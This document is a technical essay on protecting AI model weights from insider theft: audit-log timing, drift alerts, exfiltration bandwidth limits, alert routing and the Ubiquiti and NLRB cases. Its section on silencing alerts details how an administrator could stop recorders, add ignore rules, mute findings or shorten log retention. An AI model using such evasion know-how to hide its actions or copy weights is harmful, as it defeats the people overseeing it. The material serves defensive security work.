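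An audit log records actions rather than the resulting state. CloudTrail should contain one record of the administrator adding the reader and another of the administrator removing them, whether the grant lasted a month or a minute. The chance of finding the grant therefore doesn't depend on *L*, provided the log is complete and the company keeps it. CloudTrail's log files stay in the bucket indefinitely by default, according to AWS's Chinese FAQs, but customers can set rules that delete old ones.

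Continuous recording in AWS Config combines the two, because a change prompts it to look up the resource's current settings. If the administrator removes the grant before that lookup, the result may not include the thirteenth reader. This is an inference from how the service works, and it would matter only for very short grants, unless recording is delayed.

A log-based alarm and a scheduled comparison make up for each other's weaknesses. The alarm is fast and can report short-lived grants, but it fails if a log record arrives late or not at all. The comparison is slower, but it reads the permissions themselves, so it can find any lasting grant within its scope even if the log record is missing.

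### How long a copy takes

Whether a delay is acceptable depends on what the thirteenth reader can do in the meantime. Take a hypothetical model whose weights fill 1 terabyte, which is 8 × 10¹² bits, and a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second:

*copying time = 8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds*

If the person starts copying as soon as the grant takes effect, a daily check has about a 0.9% chance of running during the copy. A later check will find the grant if the administrator leaves it in place, but by then the person will already have the weights.

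An hourly check does better, but has only a 22% chance of running before the copy finishes. If a log record arrives after five minutes, the person has taken 375 gigabytes, or three-eighths of the weights, and the copy has 500 seconds left to run. In that time the tool has to evaluate the change and notify somebody, who has to understand the alert and cut off access. This is possible with an automatic response or a responder who is already watching, but it leaves no time to ask the administrator for an explanation.

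The connection may be slower in practice, or the files larger. If the files were ten times larger or the connection ten times slower, the copy would take 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. A daily check would still have only about a 9% chance of running during the copy.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

If a company can't detect the grant faster, it can make the copy slower. Let *S* be the size of the weights, *D* the detection delay and *R* the response time, which runs from the moment a person learns of the grant until that person has stopped the transfer. At an outbound rate of *B*, the amount that leaves in this time is *B × (D + R)*. To keep it below the full size of the weights, the company needs

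*B < S / (D + R)*

The table shows this calculation for 1 terabyte and a 30-minute response time. The response time is an assumption, though OpenAI has disclosed a 30-minute rule, which a later section covers.

| Detection | Detection delay | Delay plus response | Outbound limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log alarm that a person reads at once | 5 minutes | 35 minutes | about 3.8 Gbit/s |
| Daily check, longest wait | 24 hours | 24.5 hours | about 91 Mbit/s |
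| Google's 36-hour lag | 36 hours | 36.5 hours | about 61 Mbit/s |
| Log alarm on a Friday evening, unread until Monday | 63 hours 5 minutes | 63 hours 35 minutes | about 35 Mbit/s |

Replacing the daily check with a log alarm raises the allowable limit from 91 Mbit/s to 3.8 Gbit/s, a factor of 42. The higher limit is less disruptive for engineers. A limit of 91 Mbit/s could interfere with ordinary work, such as sending a dataset to a partner, and people would soon ask for exceptions. However, a log alarm helps little if nobody reads the alert. As the last row shows, an unattended alarm requires a tighter limit than a daily check that somebody acts on.

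Several things can make the calculated limit too generous:

- A partial copy may still be valuable, so the company may want to stop the transfer long before the last file leaves.
- Somebody inside could first make a smaller version of the weights, for example by storing each parameter with fewer bits. A version half the size needs half the time.
- The limit has to apply to all outgoing connections together. If each connection may carry 91 Mbit/s, ten connections can carry 910.
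- The formula covers only grants that the company detects. Someone with access that no tool reports can copy slowly for weeks.

Proposals for SL5, the strictest level of protection for model weights, also include a bandwidth limit, which a later section describes.

An outbound limit does not stop the thirteenth reader from using the weights inside the company. That person could load them onto one of the developer's servers and run the model there, perhaps after retraining it to remove its safeguards. The transfer from the bucket to the server stays within the internal network, where high speeds are normal. Only the questions and answers need to cross the boundary, and if a page of plain text is 3 kilobytes, a 91 Mbit/s connection can carry more than 3,000 pages a second. Preventing such use requires controls on who can read the weights and who can run programs on the servers.

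### Measuring the delay with test grants

Vendors' figures describe parts of the delay for customers in general. A developer can measure its own delay, including acknowledgement, by making harmless grants on purpose. The receiving identity should be one that nobody can sign in with, so that the test itself doesn't expose the weights. A test could run as follows:

1. A small group outside the response team picks a type of grant and a random time, including nights and weekends.
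2. One of them makes the grant directly in the cloud and writes down the exact time.
3. The group collects the time at which each later stage finished: the log file's arrival, the tool's result, the notice, and the moment a responder acknowledged it.
4. The group removes the grant and confirms that it has gone.
5. If no alert arrives within the time the company considers acceptable, the group counts the test as a miss and looks for the stage that failed.

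The first measurement takes little work with Cox's method, because the necessary times are already in the CloudTrail records and the storage bucket. Measuring the later stages requires test grants. The response team shouldn't know when to expect one, because people who are waiting for an alert will acknowledge it faster than usual.

Such tests can also settle points where the documentation is unclear. A Google Cloud customer can find out whether the 36-hour lag affects its feed. According to HashiCorp's *Health*, HCP Terraform compares live resources with the configuration files, but according to the company's tutorial, it compares them with the state file. If an engineer accepts a test grant in refresh-only mode, the next assessment will show whether HCP Terraform still reports it.

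A run of successful tests proves less than it seems to. Suppose the tools miss a fraction *m* of all grants and each test is independent of the others. The chance of detecting all of *n* test grants is then

*(1 − m)ⁿ*

With *m* at 10% and *n* at 30, this is about 4%. A perfect score would be unlikely with a miss rate that high, but not impossible. Setting the expression equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the results still allow at 95% confidence:

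*m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%*

Even if the tools detect all 30 test grants, they could still miss about one grant in ten. To lower that possible miss rate to 1%, the company needs 299 tests without a miss. A script can make that many grants, but asking people to acknowledge 299 false alarms would teach them to ignore real ones. The company could end most of the tests at the notification step and involve responders in only a few.

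The result also applies only to the type of grant the company tested. Testing 30 additions to the bucket's own policy, variant (a), doesn't show whether the company would detect a new member of the directory group, variant (c). If the company divides 30 tests among the four variants, each gets seven or eight, and even if it detects all eight grants of one variant, the miss rate for that variant could still be as high as about 31%.

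Rare delays are harder still to measure. In Cox's data, fewer than 1 record in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes. At that rate, 30 test grants would have at most about a 1% chance of including such a delay, so the slowest result in a small test is a poor estimate of the worst case.

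## Who receives a drift alert, and what happens next?

An alert about a changed permission can easily go to the person who changed it. For example, when somebody assigns an Azure role outside Privileged Identity Management, Microsoft emails a warning to the resource's Owners and User Access Administrators. People in both roles can grant access, so the person who made the assignment may well be one of the recipients.

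### From the tool to a person

Most tools publish an alert to a notification topic, which is a named channel that people and programs subscribe to. From there it usually takes one or more of these routes:

- Email reaches every subscriber, but nobody in particular has to answer, and each reader may assume that somebody else has.
- A chat channel is fast and easy to discuss. The administrator can also read it, and can reply "that was me, ignore it" before anyone has looked.
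- A ticket queue gives the alert an owner and a status, and records who closed it. The developer still has to decide who may close a ticket about the weights.
- A security monitoring system puts the alert in front of analysts whose job is to look for attacks.

Large companies often run the last of these from a security operations centre. Its analysts usually work from a central program that collects logs and alerts from across the company, according to *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026). They begin with triage, which means deciding whether an alert deserves investigation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of analyst. Tier 1 does the triage, Tier 2 investigates incidents, and Tier 3 hunts for hidden threats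 and examines evidence. The person who decides whether a drift alert deserves investigation may therefore be a Tier 1 analyst who has never heard of the weights bucket.

To be useful to the analyst who receives it, a drift alert should name the person who gained access, the person who granted it and the resource, and show the permissions before and after, rather than only report that "1 resource has drifted". The tool can take most of these details from the audit log and the live policy.

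Even an administrator may not understand an alert that comes without an explanation. In a question on Microsoft's forum, *received an email saying directory readers role for (org name) was assigned*, a customer asked about a warning that a role had been assigned outside PIM, although nobody in the organization had assigned one. The assignment appeared in the audit log but not in the list of role holders. This is one customer's account, and the cause may have been harmless. Microsoft also warns that customers may get duplicates of this alert, which gives them another reason to stop reading it.

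### Choosing the recipient

Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter on how Google limits its engineers' access, write that whoever reviews an audit log needs the right context and the right objective. The reviewer has to understand what an action does and why somebody might need it, and must also want to find misuse. The candidates for a drift alert about the weights differ on both counts:

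| Recipient | If the recipient made the change | Can the recipient tell that it was improper? |
|---|---|---|
| Platform team, which runs the tool | The administrator is probably a member and can explain the alert away | Knows about current outages and fixes, but may not know who should read the weights |
| Security team | Independent only if its members can't change the permissions | Can look for related events, but has to ask whether the person needed access |
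| Owner of the weights | Independent if the owner has no administrative rights | Knows the approved readers, but may not understand a technical alert |
| Internal audit | Usually independent of the engineers | Can check for an approval, but seldom works at night |
| Outside party | Independent of the administrator | Knows only what the company sends |

The platform team has a stronger case for receiving drift alerts than the table suggests. At Google, an engineer's own team reviews their use of emergency access, because colleagues can spot even well-disguised actions. Barrett and colleagues give the example of someone who repeatedly uses emergency rights on a resource they probably don't need. But they also note that an internal reviewer may be a close friend of the person under review.

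Google uses a central team for attacks from outside. Such a team can connect small oddities across several departments. It can also add extra alarms that few people know about, which would help against an insider who has studied the ordinary ones.

The person who misused cloud access can end up on the team investigating it, as one criminal case shows. In December 2020 Nickolas Sharp stole gigabytes of data from his employer, the network equipment maker Ubiquiti. He was its AWS cloud administrator and used his work credentials, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. SecurityWeek's *Former Ubiquiti Employee Who Posed as Hacker Sentenced to Prison* reports that he then joined the team responding to the theft and, while on it, sent the company a ransom demand. He also falsely told reporters that an unknown hacker had taken over the company's AWS accounts. A court sentenced him to six years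 in prison.

Sharp already had the access he used, so a drift alert might not have caught him, but his case is better evidence about who should receive one. The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case* reports that he was responsible for cloud infrastructure security, so alerts sent to "security" might still have reached him. The choice of recipient should depend on whether that person could have made the change.

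The owner of the weights, such as the head of the team that trained the model, is most likely to notice an unexpected name. Chainguard's *Audited least privilege* describes a similar change of viewpoint, in which the company watches who reaches a resource as well as what each identity may do. An owner who sees "Cleo can now read the weights" can say at once whether anyone asked for that access. However, the owner may be responsible for the improper change, or may be unavailable when the alert arrives.

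An outside party would be the hardest recipient for an insider to influence, but Barrett and colleagues note that an external auditor may want the company to hire it again. The outside party also needs an employee other than the administrator to contact.

Sending each alert to two recipients in different departments covers more of these cases than any single recipient would. STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Entra ID Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2025), a US defence guideline, tells inspectors to check that notices about requests for privileges go to both the system administrator and the security officer. A US government baseline in Tenable's *Eligible and Active highly privileged role assignments SHALL trigger an alert* names the security monitoring team as the recipient of alerts about the most powerful roles.

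It makes sense to send alerts about the weights to both the owner and the security team. The owner can judge whether the person needs access, and the security team can investigate at any hour. The platform team can still receive a copy, because it knows what was happening in the cloud at the time. But the ticketing system should not let anyone close a ticket if their name matches the one in the audit log.

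### Too many alerts to read

Even a well-chosen recipient needs time to read each alert. Estimates of how many alerts a company gets vary widely, and there is no standard measure. According to *From Hype to ROI* (2026), the median organisation receives about 100 security alerts a day and the largest ones close to 1,000, though some reports put the figure above 10,000. At five minutes each, 100 alerts would take one person more than eight hours, and 1,000 would take about 83 hours, or more than ten eight-hour shifts.

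Few of these alerts concern a real attack. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large operations centre, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to an attack. At that rate, a team that receives 100 alerts a day would see a real one about every 100 days. Analysts in these conditions start to skim by severity or silence whole classes of alert. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites a study in which analysts ignored 62% of all alerts.

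One remedy is to order the alerts better. Uetz and colleagues tested several ways to do this on eight sets of alerts, and scored each by the chance that a real alert ranks above a false one. Random order scores 0.5. Sorting by the severity that each rule's author assigned scored 0.72 on average. A combination of five signals scored 0.92 and varied less between sets.

The five signals are severity, the number of alerts close together, the variety of those alerts, their rarity, and whether they come at irregular times. An attacker who breaks in from outside tends to set off many different alerts. The administrator who adds a thirteenth reader may set off only one, which would rank low on number and variety but should rank higher on rarity if few people ever change the bucket's permissions. Uetz and colleagues didn't test single grants of this kind, and their eight datasets came from one company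 network and four test environments.

### What tfdrift keeps and loses

Drift tools add to the pile because Terraform lists a new reader and a changed label in the same way. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, a short paper written to accompany a software demonstration, proposes sorting such changes by risk. The program, tfdrift, runs Terraform's own comparison and assigns each difference to one of four tiers:

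- Critical covers access and network boundaries, including access policies, encryption key policies, firewall rules and public access settings.
- High covers computing capacity, stored data and encryption, such as a new server type or database version.
- Medium is the default for any change that matches no rule.
- Low covers tags, labels and descriptions.

If several settings on one resource have changed, the most serious change determines the tier. Engineers can edit the rules, list expected changes for the program to ignore, and have alerts sent to Slack.

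Bhagvanthakur reports that showing only Critical and High changes cut alerts by 73% and kept 94% of the security-relevant ones. The test covered more than 150 AWS Terraform workspaces, containing 847 resources, in a test sandbox. Bhagvanthakur introduced 62 changes, and the filter kept 17. Adding the list of expected changes reduced the alerts to 12.

The 94% figure is a mistake. Only eight of the 62 changes concerned security, and the filter kept seven of them, which is 87.5%. If those eight were a random sample of security changes, the 95% confidence interval for the share the filter keeps would run from about 47% to 99.7%. Bhagvanthakur acknowledges that eight events are too few for a robust estimate and calls the result directional.

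The 73% reduction also depends on the mix of changes in the test. Automatic scaling accounted for 34 of the 62 changes, and tags and similar labels for another nine. Together these make up more than two-thirds of the total, so a filter designed to remove them will do well. The reduction could be much smaller in a company with less automatic scaling.

The 6% and 12.5% loss rates are little help in predicting whether the filter will drop a change to one critical grant, because it follows fixed rules and drops the same kinds of change every time. The change it missed in the test was rated Medium and affected the software version that a Lambda function runs on. An edit to the weights bucket's access policy matches the description of Critical, so tfdrift should keep it.

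Because tfdrift is open source, an insider can read its ranking rules too and choose a change that ranks lower. Tags are an obvious choice, because tfdrift puts them in the lowest tier even when a company uses them to control access.

Other drift never reaches the filter. At first, tfdrift could scan only 20% of the test workspaces because their variable files were missing. After Bhagvanthakur changed the program to find such files, it could scan 85%. The remaining 15% produce no drift alerts, so they may matter more than the one misclassified change. Because tfdrift relies on Terraform's comparison, it also misses the new policy, the new group member and the copied weights in variants (b), (c) and (d).

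Filtering can still be worth it. Suppose a team has time to read 17 of the 62 alerts. If it picks them at random, it has a 27% chance of reading any particular one. If it reads the 17 that the filter selects, it sees seven of the eight that concern security. For the weights bucket, the developer can do better than either by sending every change to its list of readers to the owner and the security team. A bucket with thirteen approved entries should change seldom enough for people to read every alert.

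### Revert, adopt or record an exception

After someone reads the alert, the team can deal with the difference in three ways. It can revert the change, which removes the thirteenth reader from the live permissions. It can adopt the change by adding the reader to the reviewed policy. Or it can leave the policy unchanged and record an exception that allows the access until a stated time.

A program can reverse the change automatically, as Flux and Argo CD can for the objects they manage. The main argument for automatic reversal is that it shortens the exposure. In the earlier example of a 1-terabyte model, a program that removed the reader's access after five minutes would stop the copy at about three-eighths. A person who took 30 minutes to respond would be too late to stop any of it. Automatic reversal also works at night, and nobody has to ask the administrator for an explanation first.

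The main argument against reverting drift automatically is that a program can't distinguish an improper grant from an emergency fix. If an engineer has changed a permission to end an outage, restoring the old one can bring the outage back. Yang and colleagues warn that overwriting such changes can lead to downtime, compliance problems and financial penalties.

This objection is weaker for the weights than for cloud settings in general. A developer can switch on automatic reversal only for this bucket, and only for changes that add a reader. If somebody has removed a reader, perhaps because a colleague's account was stolen, the program should leave the removal in place and ask a person. Engineers will still have to read the bucket in some emergencies, but these should be rare enough to go through a separate approval.

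Reversal can also destroy evidence. Once the program has restored the old policy, investigators can no longer see the improper grant in the live permissions. They may also want to leave the grant in place for a while to learn who uses it, although that would be dangerous with model weights. Before removing the grant, the program can reduce the loss of evidence by saving the live policy and the matching audit log records somewhere the administrator can't edit.

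Reversing the grant makes the policy and the cloud match again, so the tool may close its alert before anyone checks whether the thirteenth person copied anything while they had access. The administrator also keeps the rights that made the grant possible and can repeat it. The alert should therefore stay open after the reversal until somebody has checked the log of file reads and spoken to both people.

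Some vendors put more weight on correcting the code. In *Drift Happens*, an article from the infrastructure security company Gomboc.ai, Sweeney (2025) argues that tools should check for drift continuously and propose a fix as a pull request, a change to the files that colleagues review before merging. That makes sense when the fault is in the files, but when an administrator has added a thirteenth reader, the files are already right and the team needs to change the permissions in the cloud.

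### How NSync turns changes into code

Adoption can take a lot of work. An engineer has to find out what changed, including any resources that Terraform doesn't know about, and write it all in the style of the existing files. Yang and colleagues built NSync to do this with a language model. It starts from the audit log, which also covers changes made outside Terraform, and works like this:

1. NSync takes the recorded API calls and discards those that only read information, along with repeated attempts and details such as timestamps.
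2. The language model labels each remaining call as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something.
3. NSync combines the labels for each resource and keeps only what lasted. If somebody attached a policy and later detached it, the two cancel out.
4. The model edits the Terraform files to describe the lasting changes.
5. A tool called the drift report compares the edited files with the cloud and lists what still differs. The model revises its edits until nothing does, and also reviews them for changes that nobody needed.
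6. After a success, NSync saves what it learned about the project for the next time.

A Terraform plan misses variant (b), but NSync can find it in the CloudTrail log, which records the calls that create the new policy and attach it to the thirteenth person's account.

Yang and colleagues tested NSync on five public Terraform projects with between 47 and 1,930 resources each. They created 372 scenarios, taking most of the changes from AWS's own scripts for routine maintenance and writing the others by hand. In 127 scenarios, they made a change and then undid it, so the right answer was to leave the files alone. They compared NSync with an ordinary agent that could edit files and run commands. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025.

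| System | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 49% | 71% |
| NSync without saved lessons | 76% | 95% |
| NSync | 80% | 97% |

The first column of results is the most relevant to an engineer with real drift. The researchers could tell which of three attempts was right because they had made the changes themselves. An engineer wouldn't know which was right, and one attempt in five was wrong. The researchers also produced the drift by applying altered Terraform files from a second workspace, which may leave a tidier log than a person clicking through the console during an outage. A newer model might well score higher.

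NSync's drift report is based on the assumption that every change belongs in the files. Yang and colleagues say some changes should be reverted instead, but they leave identifying those changes to future work.

### What happens when the change was illegitimate

NSync would handle the thirteenth reader as designed, by adding that person to the policy files. Some of its test scenarios also loosen access. One removes authentication from part of a web service, so anyone can reach it. Another exempts a chosen identity from every deny rule in a storage bucket's policy. NSync passes both tests only if the code it produces reproduces the weaker protection.

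The ordinary agent sometimes concluded that it should apply the existing files and undo the change in the cloud. Yang and colleagues correctly count this as an error in their test, but it would have been the right response to an improper grant of access to the weights.

NSync also discards much of what an investigator would want. It treats account details as noise, so its proposed code might not show who made the grant. It ignores changes that somebody later reversed, so it would propose nothing for a grant that was revoked after 15 minutes, although that is long enough to copy a terabyte. The original log still has these records, so a company that uses such a tool should keep the log and run its alarms on that.

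NSync only proposes code, and colleagues can still reject it, but they may overlook the grant. A pull request that says "bring the files up to date with the cloud" looks like housekeeping, and the line that adds the thirteenth reader may be one of fifty. Terraform will report no changes to make, which reviewers usually take as a good sign. If they approve the pull request, every later comparison will count the grant as correct and flag its removal as drift.

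Reviewers also have to check that machine-written code does what its description claims. In an example from *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to repair an insecure setting. The model turned off a server's public internet address, which looked like an improvement but was unrelated to the fault.

It is safer to treat any adopted grant as a new request for access. The team first removes the thirteenth reader, then asks the owner of the weights whether that person should have access. The tool can put lines that add a reader in a separate pull request, with the name of whoever made the original change. That person shouldn't be able to approve the pull request.

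### Exceptions and emergency access

A dated exception covers drift that should be neither reversed nor adopted into the policy. For example, an engineer may need to read the weights bucket for one night to repair damaged files. Removing the access would stop the repair, but adding it to the policy would make it permanent. The exception should state who has access to what, why, who approved it, and when it ends.

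People tend to leave the end date off an exception because, as Yelp's *TTL as a Service* (2018) puts it, "No one asks for their access to be taken away." Without an end date, the exception leaves an unreviewed permission in place indefinitely. The access should end when the exception does. If only the exception expires, the engineer can keep reading the weights until somebody deals with the new alert.

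With expiry times on record, a tool can treat emergency access as expected drift. For each live grant that isn't in the reviewed policy, it looks for an approved request and compares the two:

| What the tool finds | What should happen |
|---|---|
| A request for the same person, resource and rights that hasn't expired | Record the access and inform the owner |
| A matching request that has expired | Remove the access and raise an alert |
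| A request for less than the person received | Remove the excess and raise an alert |
| No approved request | Treat it as an out-of-band grant |

Suppose the engineer gets approval at 2 a.m. to read the bucket until 6 a.m. A check at 3 a.m. finds both the grant and the request, so it pages nobody. If the grant is still there at 7 a.m., it is drift. If the administrator gave the engineer a role on the whole project instead of the bucket, the 3 a.m. check should already raise an alert.

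This comparison requires a request that a program can read. At Google, employees can attach a ticket or case number to an action in the audit log, which Barrett and colleagues call structured justification. If a support worker opens a customer's payment details, a program can check that the case number belongs to that customer. A sentence such as "needed for debugging" would be much harder to check. For the weights, the program could check that the ticket describes an open incident affecting the bucket.

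This process doesn't work if the administrator can both approve and grant the request. The developer therefore needs a second person on call who can approve emergency access at 2 a.m. If that person doesn't answer, the engineer may have to go ahead without approval, but the alert should still go out and stay open until somebody reviews the access.

Approval emails need the same attention as drift alerts. For directory roles, Microsoft's *Email notifications in PIM* says Security Administrators get no email while a request is waiting for approval, only when it is complete. A security team that relies on those emails would learn of emergency access only after it had begun.

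A matching request shows why the engineer had access, but not what the engineer did with it. Barrett and colleagues warn that when emergency rights open a general command session, the log may record only that the session took place, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools that record the commands. They recommend narrow tools that do one job and log each action. An engineer repairing damaged files could then run a program that replaces them from a backup, without being able to download the weights.

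## Can an administrator silence the alerts?

An administrator with broad enough rights can stop or hide drift alerts at any stage, from recording a change to delivering the alert. The settings that do this have ordinary uses, such as pausing alerts during maintenance or muting a rule that keeps reporting something harmless. Someone designing safeguards needs to know who can use each setting and whether anyone else would find out.

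### Suppression at each stage

| Stage | Kind of setting | Who can use it | Where its use appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Stopped recorder, or one that leaves out some resource types | Anyone with administrative rights over AWS Config in that account | The recorder's own history, and CloudTrail |
| Comparison in Terraform | Ignore rule in the policy files | Anyone who can get a change merged | The repository's history |
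| Comparison in Argo CD or Flux | Paused controller, or an ignore rule for one object | Anyone who can edit the controller's settings | The repository, if the settings are kept there; otherwise the Kubernetes audit log, if it is on |
| Finding | Rule that mutes, suppresses or archives findings | Anyone with editing rights in the scanner | The provider's or vendor's audit log |
| Delivery | Removed subscription, or a mail filter | The topic's owner, the subscriber or a mail administrator | The cloud's audit log for subscriptions, the mail system's log for filters |

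AWS's *Working with the configuration recorder* explains that AWS Config stores a configuration item for its own recorder, by default and free of charge. The service updates this item when somebody stops, starts or deletes the recorder or changes the resource types it covers. AWS warns that such changes can make compliant resources appear noncompliant, or the reverse. Results for deleted resources may also remain after recording stops, so a dashboard should show the time of the last recorded change alongside the result.

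Recording can fail by accident. If a security team tightens access with an organisation-wide policy, the policy may remove permissions that AWS Config needs to record.

The recorder's history doesn't alert anyone by itself. Elastic's *AWS Configuration Recorder Stopped* describes a ready-made alarm for Elastic's log-search software that searches CloudTrail every ten minutes for successful requests to stop a recorder. Each search covers the past hour, so at least one search will include any record that arrives up to 50 minutes late. The alarm would have missed the slowest record in Cox's measurements, which took more than 16 hours to arrive. It covers only stopped recorders, so a company needs similar alarms for deleted recorders and for changes to the list of recorded resources.

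At the comparison stage, an ignore rule makes Terraform leave certain settings out of its plan. Engineers use one when another program legitimately changes a value, such as the number of servers. But if the rule covers the weights bucket's policy, the plan won't include removing a thirteenth reader. Colleagues see the rule when they review the file containing it, but it may then stay there for years. It makes sense to list every ignore rule that affects access to the weights and to review the list regularly.

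Pausing a controller is normal during an incident, because otherwise it might undo an emergency fix. A paused Flux object keeps the status from its last run and is marked as suspended, so a dashboard that shows only the status could look healthy. In HCP Terraform, workspace administrators can also turn off drift assessments for their workspace, unless the organisation's owners make them compulsory.

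Muting a finding usually hides it without deleting it. Google's Security Command Center, for example, leaves muted findings out of the default view but keeps them for audits. An investigator can find them later, but the weights may be gone by then. A broad mute rule that someone wrote months earlier for a test project with too many alerts could also hide the finding about the thirteenth reader.

Delivery is the easiest stage to overlook because part of it happens outside the cloud. Even when the notification topic works, a filter in the recipient's mailbox can move every message to a folder nobody reads. Some notification emails also contain an unsubscribe link that anyone with the message can use. AWS can instead require a signed-in request to unsubscribe, which ties each removal to an identity.

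### What Nickolas Sharp changed

Sharp, the Ubiquiti administrator who joined the team investigating his own theft, altered log retention policies and other files to conceal what he had done, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*. He also changed the names of session files to make it look as if his coworkers were responsible.

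A retention policy sets how long a system keeps its logs. Shortening it can remove records that investigators need, though it doesn't stop an alarm from firing. A company that watches only for stopped logging would miss the change.

Sharp pleaded guilty to intentionally damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and making false statements to the FBI. Prosecutors describe the retention changes as part of the damage, in an account drawn from the indictment, court filings and statements in court. Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023) reports that the judge rejected his claim that the theft had begun as an "unsanctioned security drill".

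The Record reports that a surviving log captured Sharp's home internet address while he was copying the company's code, which led investigators to him. An accident exposed the address, so the case is weak evidence that partial logs are enough. It more strongly suggests that one person's administrative rights can cover both the data and the records of who took it.

### The allegations at the National Labor Relations Board

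A second case concerns the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that handles complaints of unfair labour practices. Its central claims remain unproven. In April 2025, Daniel Berulis, who worked on the agency's cloud systems, made a sworn declaration about staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an initiative President Trump had created that January. His lawyers sent the declaration to Congress with Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025).

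Berulis alleges that:

- A manager relayed instructions in early March to give DOGE staff the highest level of access, and to keep no records of the accounts created for them.
- A network monitoring tool was off, some logs were missing, and several internal alerting systems were also off.
- Somebody had changed sign-in policies without the usual paperwork or approval.
- Around 10 gigabytes of data appeared to leave the agency's case management system, and outbound network traffic rose sharply.
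- Instructions later came down to abandon a planned report to the federal government's cyber incident team.

Berulis saw some of this himself, including the disabled tools and the traffic, but heard about the instructions from others. He describes the accounts as "tenant owner" level and ranks them above Global Administrator, although Microsoft's directory has no higher role. He acknowledges that he can't prove exactly what data left. The agency had no central system for security logs and alerts, and its team could not detect an insider in real time. Some of the gaps may therefore be due to weak monitoring rather than an attempt to hide something.

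The agency's spokesperson denied the central claim, saying that DOGE had neither requested nor received access to its systems and that an internal investigation had found no breach, according to NPR (2025). A White House spokesperson told NPR that the DOGE team had been "extremely public and transparent" in its work, including at the NLRB. The agency later confirmed to FedScoop that its inspector general was investigating.

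*Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), a later audit by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found no sign-ins between 16 April and 25 July 2025 by the two DOGE staff assigned to the NLRB. NLRB officials told GAO that DOGE had first contacted them on 15 April. GAO did not examine the weeks before 16 April, to avoid overlapping with the inspector general's work, so its finding neither confirms nor refutes the allegations about March.

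The agency had also deleted the two employees' accounts on individual systems before GAO asked to see them, so GAO could not verify what access those accounts had carried. The agency had kept the primary accounts through which staff reached the other systems, and GAO checked the sign-in logs for those. beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) reproduces a Wired article that goes further than GAO's account, treating the deletions as the loss of the records showing what DOGE staff had accessed. According to the same article, the inspector general's investigation was continuing as of July 2026.

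The agency may have deleted the account only because its user had left, which is good practice, but saving a copy of its permissions first would have let GAO verify them. Billing records may also help when the usual logs are missing. Berulis said he noticed that cloud bills had risen by 8% in a month, although the report listed no new resources. A higher bill doesn't prove theft, but an administrator who controls the monitoring tools may be unable to hide it from the finance department.

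### A separate security account

An AI developer can put its rules, stored logs and notification topics in an AWS account that the weights bucket's administrators can't enter. The administrator who adds the thirteenth reader then has no authority over most of the later stages. The security team administers this account, and its members should have no right to grant access to the weights, because they would then have the same conflict of interest.

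The recorder is harder to separate because it runs in the account whose resources it records. The organisation can use a service control policy to prevent everyone in that account, including local administrators and the root user, from stopping or altering the recorder. Somebody still has to maintain it, so the policy usually exempts one role. Anyone who can assume that role is also exempt, so an access analyser should examine the role as carefully as the ones that read the weights.

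Service control policies don't apply to the organisation's management account, the top-level account that creates and pays for the others. People with sufficient rights there can also edit or remove the policies. By default, AWS gives the management account an administrative role in each account it creates, so its administrators may be able to reach the weights as well as the alerts.

Because of the exemption, the developer should keep the management account almost empty, with no weights or training jobs, and engineers shouldn't use it for daily work. The organisation can delegate administration of AWS Config and other security services to the security account, which reduces the need to sign in to the management account. But someone signed in to the management account could withdraw that delegation, so any sign-in there should alert people who can't use the account themselves.

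Other providers have equivalent roles. On Google Cloud, a super administrator of the company directory can take control of the cloud organisation. On Azure, a Global Administrator of the Microsoft directory can gain the right to assign roles across every subscription attached to that directory. A security team that watches only the cloud's own administrators would miss both.

### What service-linked recorders protect

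AWS offers a second type of recorder, the service-linked recorder, that account administrators can't simply switch off. It belongs to another AWS service, such as Security Hub, which collects security findings. According to AWS's *Stopping the customer managed configuration recorder*, a service-linked recorder is always recording, and the only way to stop it is to delete it.

AWS also refuses to delete a service-linked recorder while the linked service is using it, according to its *PutServiceLinkedConfigurationRecorder*. In practice, whoever can turn off the linked service therefore controls the recorder. If the weights account's administrator can turn off Security Hub, the recorder gives little protection from that person. An organisation-wide denial can remove that permission, but the protection then depends on who controls the management account.

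Deleting the recorder does not delete its history. AWS's *delete_service_linked_configuration_recorder* says customers can still retrieve the history through AWS's programming interface, but it disappears from the AWS Config console until they create a new recorder for the same service. An investigator who checked only the console could wrongly conclude that the history was gone.

Service-linked recorders can also help catch short-lived grants, which daily recording can miss. If a customer's own recorder covers a resource type daily and a service-linked recorder with the "paid" scope covers it continuously, the higher frequency takes precedence. Lowering the frequency on the customer's recorder then has no effect on that type.

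AWS, not the customer, decides what a service-linked recorder covers. If the scope is "internal", recording continues, but the customer gets no configuration items through the usual delivery channel. A developer should check that the recorder covers users, roles and policies as well as buckets, and test whether the developer's own rules still run when this is the only active recorder.

AWS also has service-linked rules, which customers can read but not edit or delete while they subscribe to the linked service. AWS says its service teams own these rules and define them in advance. This protects the rules from a local administrator, but it also means they can't list a developer's twelve approved readers. The customer has to write the rule that would detect a thirteenth reader, and must rely on its own safeguards to protect that rule.

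### Log copies that operators can't alter

Sharp changed retention policies, and a storage lock is the most direct defence against that. AWS's version has two modes for files in a bucket. In governance mode, people with a special permission can override the lock. In compliance mode, nobody in the account, including the root user, can shorten a locked log file's retention period or delete the file before that period ends.

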